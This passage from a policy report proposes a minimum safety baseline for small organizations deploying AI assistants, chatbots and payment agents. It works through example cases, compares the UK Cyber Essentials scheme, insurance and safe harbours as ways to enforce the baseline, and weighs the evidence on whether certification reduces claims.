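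### The charity of 12

Only staff use the charity's assistant, so only the core applies. Suppose the charity buys a business subscription, switches off web browsing and training on its data, and connects the assistant to the folder of open cases. It completes its impact assessment, updates its privacy notice and briefs everyone. Two workers then compare 20 summaries with the original notes and find that one left out a severe allergy. They change the assistant's instructions to put health information first, then repeat the test on 20 new notes and find no errors.

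The charity passes because its rule that workers open the original note before acting on a summary protects clients. The second test would not be enough on its own, since twenty clean results are still compatible with an error in about one summary in seven, but it shows staff why they should follow the rule.

The same charity would fail the baseline if three of its workers found the approved assistant slow and used their personal accounts instead. Its list of systems would be wrong, and those workers would not be following its data rule. The charity should stop the personal use at once and find out whether any case notes have left its systems, since that may be a breach it has to report. It should also ask why people avoid the approved assistant, which it can keep running.

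A manager's request to know which families to see first is hard to classify. If the assistant sorts the families by the eviction date in each file, it applies a fixed rule, which Anthropic exempts from its high-risk requirements. If the manager asks who needs help most urgently, the assistant weighs one family's circumstances against another's. That is a recommendation about people, so all three extra requirements apply.

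Sorting by date seems barely acceptable under the core. The model could misread a date or miss a file that has none, and that family would drop to the bottom unnoticed. The worker should check each date against the file and look separately at families with no date. Sorting by a spreadsheet column would be safer, if the charity is willing to fill it in.

### The online shop of 20

The shop's chatbot talks to the public, so the shop must meet the core requirements, have a handover rule and read conversations regularly. The shop passes if the supplier gives written answers about the model vendor and spending, the chat window has a clear notice, and the shop has corrected the faults it found in testing. Suppose the first 100 questions produce three wrong answers, all because the returns document predates a change in the shop's terms. The owner replaces the document, asks 100 new questions and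 finds no errors. Up to about 3% of answers could still be wrong, which is acceptable if the shop honours what the chatbot mistakenly promises and reads a sample of conversations each week.

It fails if the supplier will not name the model vendor, even if the chatbot works well. A marketing page that promises "enterprise-grade AI" does not count as an answer. The owner will be tempted to accept it anyway as the launch date approaches, but the baseline has to be strict here because switching suppliers costs far less before launch than after.

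Suppose the supplier offers to let the chatbot give a €5 voucher to any customer whose parcel is late. The sum is trivial, but the chatbot would gain the power to act. Whether the shop should accept depends on which software decides that a parcel is late. If the shop sends 200 orders a day and the courier's system marks ten as late, a program that checks the courier's records and allows one voucher per order limits the loss to €50 a day. If the model relies on what customers tell it, false claims could raise the loss to 200 vouchers, or €1,000 a day, and customers share tricks like this online.

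The shop passes with the courier check and a daily cap of €100. It can cancel unused vouchers, so nobody needs to approve each one, and comparing vouchers with late parcels once a week is enough. Without the courier check, the cap would still limit the loss, but dishonest customers could use it up each morning and leave nothing for the people with late parcels. In that case, the shop should have its staff issue the vouchers.

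### The bookkeeping firm of 8

The firm's agent can take actions, so the core and the three requirements on actions apply. The firm passes if the bank or payment software restricts the agent to approved payees and caps the payments it makes without a person's approval at a total of €1,000 in any 24 hours across all clients. A person approves every payment above €200, and someone compares the bank's list with the invoices each morning. Before launch, the firm has the agent attempt a payment to an unlisted account and keeps a record of the bank's refusal as evidence.

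Suppose instead that the bank offers no such cap, and the supplier suggests writing the limit into the agent's instructions. The firm then fails the baseline, even if the agent has behaved well in tests. It can still deploy a narrower version that prepares payments for a person to release. This would keep much of the benefit, because typing in invoices usually takes longer than releasing the payments.

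Payroll is harder to judge. One client has 40 employees, and the firm's payroll clerk approves their wages in a single batch. OpenAI requires human review of transactions that materially affect people's interests, but its policy does not define review. Forty separate approvals would take longer and might make the clerk less attentive.

Suppose the payroll software shows the clerk the three lines that differ from last month: a new employee, someone who has left and a changed bank account. She checks the first two with the client and phones the employee about the third, using a number already on file. She also compares the total with the client's own figure. That is a real review of the whole batch, so the firm passes. If the screen showed only a total and a button, the firm would fail. Even a careful clerk could miss an error this way, because if the agent overlooked an employee's extra hours,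 that employee would appear among the 37 unchanged lines. Comparing the totals should reveal the error, provided the client calculated its figure independently.

### Three objections

The baseline is too low for some serious uses. A care home might want a language model to control its door locks, or a helpline might want a chatbot to talk to people who are thinking of suicide. A small organization should not launch either system just because it has completed every row of both tables. The baseline should include a statement that it is not enough wherever a mistake could injure someone before a person can step in. Such uses need specialists, and often a regulator's approval.

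Anthropic's rules for physical equipment are an example of more demanding requirements. When a model controls hazardous equipment without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must go to a safe state if it loses its connection, and it must enforce its own limits on things like speed, temperature or dose, whatever the model outputs. These limits work like the bank's payment cap, but much more is at stake.

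A firm of three should be able to manage the baseline, despite the opposite objection that even eight requirements, let alone sixteen, are too many for it. Three architects who use an assistant to draft letters need only the eight. They might spend two hours on the vendor's terms and settings, and about an hour each on the list, the data rule, the limits, the test and the plan. The privacy notice and a conversation over lunch would take another hour, for a total of eight hours, or €400 at €50 an hour. Everything fits in one shared document of two or three pages.

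The objection is stronger when the system can act. A morning check of payments takes as long at a firm of three as at a firm of 30, and on some days nobody at the smaller firm will be free to do it. A sole trader cannot get a second opinion on a payment. These organizations should use agents that prepare work and leave the last step to a person. They lose some convenience, but an exemption for very small firms would cover businesses that one bad night could close, and their clients would have no way of knowing that the firm took fewer precautions.

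The last objection is that people will tick the boxes and change nothing. Any list carries this risk. The institute's signature form, for example, proves little more than that an employee received a policy. But most of the evidence in the tables comes from the work itself, such as a refused test payment or a correction to a wrong answer, so faking it would be almost as much trouble as complying. Records that show no failures are suspicious. If a reviewer has approved 600 recommendations and changed none, the model may be excellent, but it is more likely that the reviewer isn't reading them.

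People can also forge evidence, and a language model can easily produce a convincing test log in a minute. An outsider who doubts the paperwork can ask for a demonstration. For example, the owner can find a conversation from last Tuesday in the log, or switch the system off while the visitor times it. Genuine evidence also becomes outdated when the supplier replaces the model, so each record needs to include the model's version and the date.

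## Who should set the baseline and check it

Someone has to write the list of requirements, and someone outside the organization has to check the records. A starting point for choosing them is the principle from law and economics that a duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

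### The cheapest preventer

Chatbot suppliers, rather than the small firms that use them, should be responsible for setting spending caps. Suppose 500 firms use the same supplier and each needs a cap. If every owner spends 15 minutes finding and changing the setting, that takes 125 hours in total, and some owners will never do it. One of the supplier's engineers could spend ten hours making a cap the default for all 500 firms.

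This argument holds only if someone can tell in advance who can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party must also know about the danger and lose something if it does nothing, and the parties must be unable to settle the matter themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the cheapest precaution no matter which of them the law made responsible. A 20-person company can't bargain with OpenAI, so it matters a great deal whom the law makes responsible.

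Another premise, that one party can prevent the harm alone, is often false. In most of the five failure classes, the vendor or supplier can cheaply do one part of the prevention, and the deployer can cheaply do another.

| Failure class | Cheapest for the vendor or chatbot supplier | Cheapest for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| False or harmful statements | Provide a tool for running test questions and announce model changes | Supply accurate, current terms and write the correct answers |
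| Disclosure of data | Keep customers' files apart and switch off training by default | Decide which files the system can open |
| Mistaken or unauthorized actions | Ship agents that cannot pay, send or delete until someone allows it | Grant only the permissions the task needs |
| Runaway or stolen usage | Switch on a hard cap and limit each key to one service | Keep keys private and raise the cap when necessary |
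| Unfair or unreviewed decisions | Test the product on paired cases and share the results | Review each person's case and tell the person about the AI |

The split resembles CSET's advice to rely on a cloud service but limit what the system can do. Sometimes a third company can prevent the harm most easily. For example, the bookkeeping firm's bank can enforce a payment cap more reliably than either the firm or its supplier.

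The principle also explains why the victim is rarely the right choice. Moffatt could have checked Air Canada's refund page in a minute, but having every customer check every answer would take far more time than having the airline test its chatbot once.

A misled customer still needs one business to complain to, and the courts in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases sensibly chose the one that owned the website. That business can in theory recover its loss from the supplier, but the supplier's standard contract may exclude such claims. A law that relied only on the deployer's liability would therefore put little pressure on the supplier, which set the defaults.

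### Vendors and chatbot suppliers

The UK Government's "secure by design" policy similarly makes technology developers responsible for building in security. A vendor can protect thousands of firms with one change, as Google did when it stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini.

However, a vendor that writes its own baseline can choose defaults that increase its sales. Google's billing system kept raising the tyre shop's charging threshold during the attack, which does not seem designed to protect the customer. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write the list of safe defaults, but it doesn't make anyone else better able to switch them on.

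Chatbot suppliers know more than vendors about how a shop uses its chatbot, and a new British scheme could be a model for checking those suppliers. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* describes a badge for outsourced IT services that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched with IASME in December 2026. The badge covers one named service, not the whole company or its customers. A similar badge for chatbots could confirm that the product has a hard cap, keeps customers' files apart, identifies itself as AI and lets the deployer export the logs, which would leave the shop with far fewer questions to ask.

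Many suppliers are small firms, and the cost of an assessment could drive some of them out of the market, as the GDPR appears to have done. But for a supplier with only 20 customers, a €2,000 assessment costs €100 per customer. A supplier that can't recover that amount probably can't afford to maintain a payment agent safely either.

### Legislators and standards bodies

Only a legislator can bind a firm that has no insurer and no demanding customers, or protect people who never signed a contract with it. Some respondents to the UK's 2024 consultation on AI security wanted the code's requirements to be mandatory, and a few wanted this immediately. The UK Government kept the code voluntary, citing the 80% of respondents who supported its plan for a code followed by a global standard. That support is weak evidence that voluntary rules are enough, because most responses came from organizations,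 including trade associations whose members would have had to comply.

Laws also go out of date, and some change before they apply, as the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's AI law did. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting only the general duty in the statute and leaving the detailed list to a body that can revise it every year.

A standards organization could set the baseline. The UK Government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. But the people with time to attend meetings tend to come from large companies, and the resulting standard includes requirements that the bookkeeping firm could not realistically meet.

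Some respondents asked for more detailed provisions. The government put the detail in an implementation guide instead, partly because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Large firms benefit from flexible wording because they employ people who can interpret it. An owner without such staff is better off with an instruction such as "set a hard monthly cap" than with a duty to manage risk appropriately. ETSI could keep its full standard and publish a two-page version for ordinary deployers, provided that some of them help write it.

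### Cyber Essentials, the nearest precedent

The UK already has a short security baseline for organizations of every size. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* presents the certification scheme of that name as the government's recommended minimum. The scheme began in 2014, after a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organizations. Investigators judged that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped the attacks, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. The controls therefore passed the first test of a baseline because they addressed recorded failures.

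To get a Cyber Essentials certificate, an organization must have firewalls, configure its devices securely, give accounts only the access they need, protect against malware and install security updates. At the basic level, it answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs the answers and an assessor reviews them. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

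The audit seems to catch problems that self-assessment misses. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, the IT manager of a lighting manufacturer says the company already had about 90% of the requirements in place when it assessed itself. The audit still found things that were not quite right, and the company corrected them.

After 12 years, few small firms take part in Cyber Essentials. The figures below come from *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) by CyberSmart, which sells security services to small firms. The report compares official certificate counts with the number of British businesses that have employees.

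| Size of firm | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Of which Plus | Certificates as a share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 4,801 | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 3,679 | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 2,150 | 51.6% |

The last figure is probably too high, because one large company can hold several certificates. Tech Monitor cites a government survey in which only 21% of large businesses, and 3% of all businesses, were certified. In the same survey, only 12% of all businesses had heard of the scheme, but 21% had controls in all five areas, so many firms take the precautions without buying the certificate.

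Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, gives a total of 61,430 certificates, compared with CyberSmart's 46,245. Muncaster's figure counts firms with the higher-level certificate twice, since they must first get the basic one.

Price may become less of an obstacle. On 3 November 2026 the UK government announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses, cutting the basic fee to between £80 and £125 plus VAT, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The discount was announced for businesses, so a charity would need to check whether it qualifies.

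### Does certification reduce claims?

Officials rely heavily on the statistic that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Clark, then the responsible minister, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* in October 2024 that this proved the scheme improves security. The figure comes from the insurer that provides free cover with the certificate. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was an 80% reduction compared with organizations that had the same policy but no certificate.

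The comparison has a serious weakness because organizations choose whether to certify, and Pye Tait acknowledges that those that do may already be more inclined towards good security. Eligible certified organizations also get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, while uncertified ones presumably paid for their policies, perhaps because they expected trouble. Some certified firms told Pye Tait that they had larger policies elsewhere, and they might claim on those instead.

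These effects multiply. A 92% reduction means that uncertified policyholders claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. Suppose the certificate prevented nothing, but uncertified policyholders were three times as likely to suffer an attack because they were less careful, and twice as likely to claim after an attack because they remembered the policy they had paid for. If certified firms also made half their claims to another insurer, uncertified policyholders would claim 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times as often, which is close to the reported 12.5.

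Those factors are guesses, and it would be surprising if the certificate had no effect. Better data could settle the matter, but the government does not have it. *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament in December 2025, confirmed that officials do not know whether certified organizations had reported incidents, then cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence.

Technical studies give better evidence that the controls work. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) analysed 45 incident reports from a security company and found that the controls, when in place, can stop ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) in its early stages. The study doesn't show how many certified firms keep the controls in place all year.

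The wealth manager St James's Place provides a test with less self-selection. In 2023 it began requiring its more than 2,800 partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, so careful firms were no longer the only ones to certify. In Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, its cyber security director reported about 80% fewer incidents. However, this is the company's own before-and-after figure, with no comparison group. Such figures can also mislead if a bad year prompted the change, because incidents would often have fallen after such a year anyway. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organizations were more likely to improve on all five controls after a damaging incident.

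Other companies have noticed much less. Pye Tait asked 315 users of the scheme whether incidents had fallen since they began using it to manage risks from suppliers. Only 8% said yes, while 35% said no and 57% could not tell.

The true effect is probably positive but well below 92%. Even a small effect could justify the £80 fee. Counting only the fee, the certificate would pay for itself if it prevented one £5,000 loss in about 60 years.

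The Cyber Essentials scheme is a less reliable template for checking language models than laptops. A firewall behaves the same way until someone changes it, but a supplier can replace a language model the day after an assessment. A yearly certificate could therefore cover payment caps and permissions quite well, but the accuracy of a chatbot's answers needs repeated tests. Cyber Essentials certification can't replace a separate baseline for language models, since a certified bookkeeping firm could still have an agent that pays forged invoices.

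### Large customers

Governments and large companies can require a baseline in their contracts, and this has worked better than persuasion alone. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users said they first got Cyber Essentials mainly because government contracts required it, making this the most common main reason. CyberSmart shows that about 24% of recent certificates followed from a government or commercial contract. Muncaster reports that no organization certified in the past year because a customer had asked, but this is probably because the form's options changed. CyberSmart shows the answer "required by a customer" falling to zero in 2024.

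More than 230 large companies have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to require the certificate from suppliers where the risk justifies it. They can refer small suppliers for free certification.

Consumers impose no such conditions, so this would have little effect on the online shop. A large customer also protects its own interests first. The bookkeeping firm's biggest client might insist on a cap for its own account without asking about the other 29 clients. The charity's equivalent of a large customer is a funder, but funders rarely use this power. Grant conditions led to only 185 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026.

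Suppliers also complain of duplicate paperwork. A large business told Pye Tait that, although it holds the certificate, none of its customers' questionnaires allow it to skip the remaining questions. A shared baseline should still help, since 76% of users said certification reduced this burden at least a little. Buyers would have to accept the certificate as the answer to the questions it covers.

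### Insurers as private regulators

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should make good AI risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. Insurers would then face fewer claims and set more accurate prices, and careful customers would pay less. In "Outsourcing Regulation" (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue had already argued more generally that insurers can sometimes regulate behaviour better than the state, because they collect data on losses and can charge careless customers more.

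An insurer has one advantage over most regulators because it loses money when a precaution fails. But insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Li and Liao (2025) describe this effect in cyber insurance. A deductible and the insurer's right to refuse a claim after a false answer both limit it.

The essay's main evidence is its claim that cyber insurance has raised standards across the whole industry. It cites no study for this, and other assessments are much less favourable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) concludes that most policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of an attack rather than prevent it, and that many small firms have no cyber insurance. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, supports a larger role for insurers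 but calls cyber insurance an "under-realised" way of governing risk. Only about 2% of recent Cyber Essentials certificates went to organizations that said an insurer had required one.

There are economic reasons for this. For years, cyber insurers competed for customers in a young market, and most neither gave discounts for good security nor firmly required it. An insurer that pays to find out which precautions work can't easily stop rivals from copying them, and a customer it has helped make safer can leave at the next renewal. Inspection is also too expensive for small policies, since an insurer that charges a firm £500 a year will not spend £1,350 on an audit. In "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance" (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz therefore doubt that insurers can do much of a regulator's work.

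Many insurers began to require two-step login and backups when ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020. Supporters can cite this as evidence that insurers learn from heavy losses, but the requirements came after the damage. The OECD essay's own historical example also gives reason for caution about relying on insurers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they did not understand, which helped the danger spread.

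Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that leads to no claim. If the charity's assistant reveals a family's history, the family may never sue. Insurers therefore seem well suited to checking a baseline someone else has written, especially for firms that move money, but poorly suited to writing one for everybody.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects an organization from some legal consequences if it can show it met a recognised standard. Some American states already do this for data breaches. Ohio's 2018 law gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's.

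In 2025, Texas adopted a cybersecurity safe harbour for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It protects them from exemplary damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, if they meet a standard that rises with size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as a password policy and staff training, while one with 100 or more needs a full security framework. Headcount is a poor guide for AI, because the bookkeeping firm of eight would get the lightest duties whatever its system could do. A safe harbour for AI should depend on whether the system can act, talk to the public or influence decisions about people.

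Texas's separate AI law shows how a safe harbour can fail to protect small deployers. One of its defences covers organizations that discover a violation through their own review while substantially following NIST's framework for generative AI, but that framework is far too long for most eight-person firms to follow.

How much legal protection a deployer should get for meeting the baseline is a difficult choice. Reducing its fines and punitive damages, while still making it compensate the people it harmed, would be better than shielding it from every claim. The Texas breach law takes roughly this approach. If Air Canada had held a certificate that defeated every claim, Moffatt would not have recovered his C$812, although the chatbot had misled him.

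Such limited protection is a weak incentive on its own. In the online shop's estimates, false claims that end in court cost an average of $100 a year, while the baseline takes about €4,300 of staff time in the first year. Even complete immunity from those claims would not persuade a purely self-interested owner to adopt the baseline. The safe harbour must therefore be combined with a duty to act and a penalty for firms that do nothing.

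### Three arrangements compared

| | Voluntary code | Certificate required by buyers or insurers | Legal duty with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the list | Government or a standards body | A scheme owner, such as the NCSC | Legislators set the duty and a standards body the details |
| Who checks | Usually nobody | An assessor, every year | A regulator or court, mostly after a complaint |
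| What happens to a firm that ignores it | Nothing directly | It may lose contracts or cover | It risks a penalty and has no safe harbour |
| Whom it misses | Firms that have not heard of it | Firms that sell to the public and have no insurance | Firms whose failures nobody reports |

A voluntary code mostly helps owners who were already looking for advice. It can have some indirect legal force, since a court may treat a well-known code as evidence of what a careful business would have done, although the Hamm court ruled against Aesthetify without needing one.

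Certificates reach further, but unevenly. The bookkeeping firm might lose its largest client if it refused to certify, while refusing would probably not affect the shop. Katherine Kearns of the consultancy S-RM told Tech Monitor that a scheme needs a strong driver, such as a regulation or customers' expectations, and that Cyber Essentials lacks one. That judgement may be too harsh, since the number of certificates rose by about 20% in the latest year, but the fact that only 1.4% of the smallest firms hold one supports her view.

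The legal duty is the only arrangement that applies to all three example organizations, and it seems the best choice for dealing with harm to other people. It should require vendors and suppliers to ship safe defaults, and deployers to set permissions, supply accurate information and review decisions about people. The law need not penalize deployers for stolen usage, because a shop with an $18,000 bill has already suffered the loss. It should instead act on the vendor, for instance by making it bear charges above a spending cap that it failed to offer.

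A standards body could then write the short list together with small deployers. A signed self-assessment would be enough for the charity's assistant and the shop's chatbot if their suppliers held a badge. An agent that moves clients' money should have an outside check each year, which an insurer or large client could accept instead of its own questionnaire.

Regulators will never visit most eight-person firms, so an owner could ignore the duty for years without being caught. The safe defaults would still give that firm's clients some protection, because its agent could not release payments until the owner turned that ability on.
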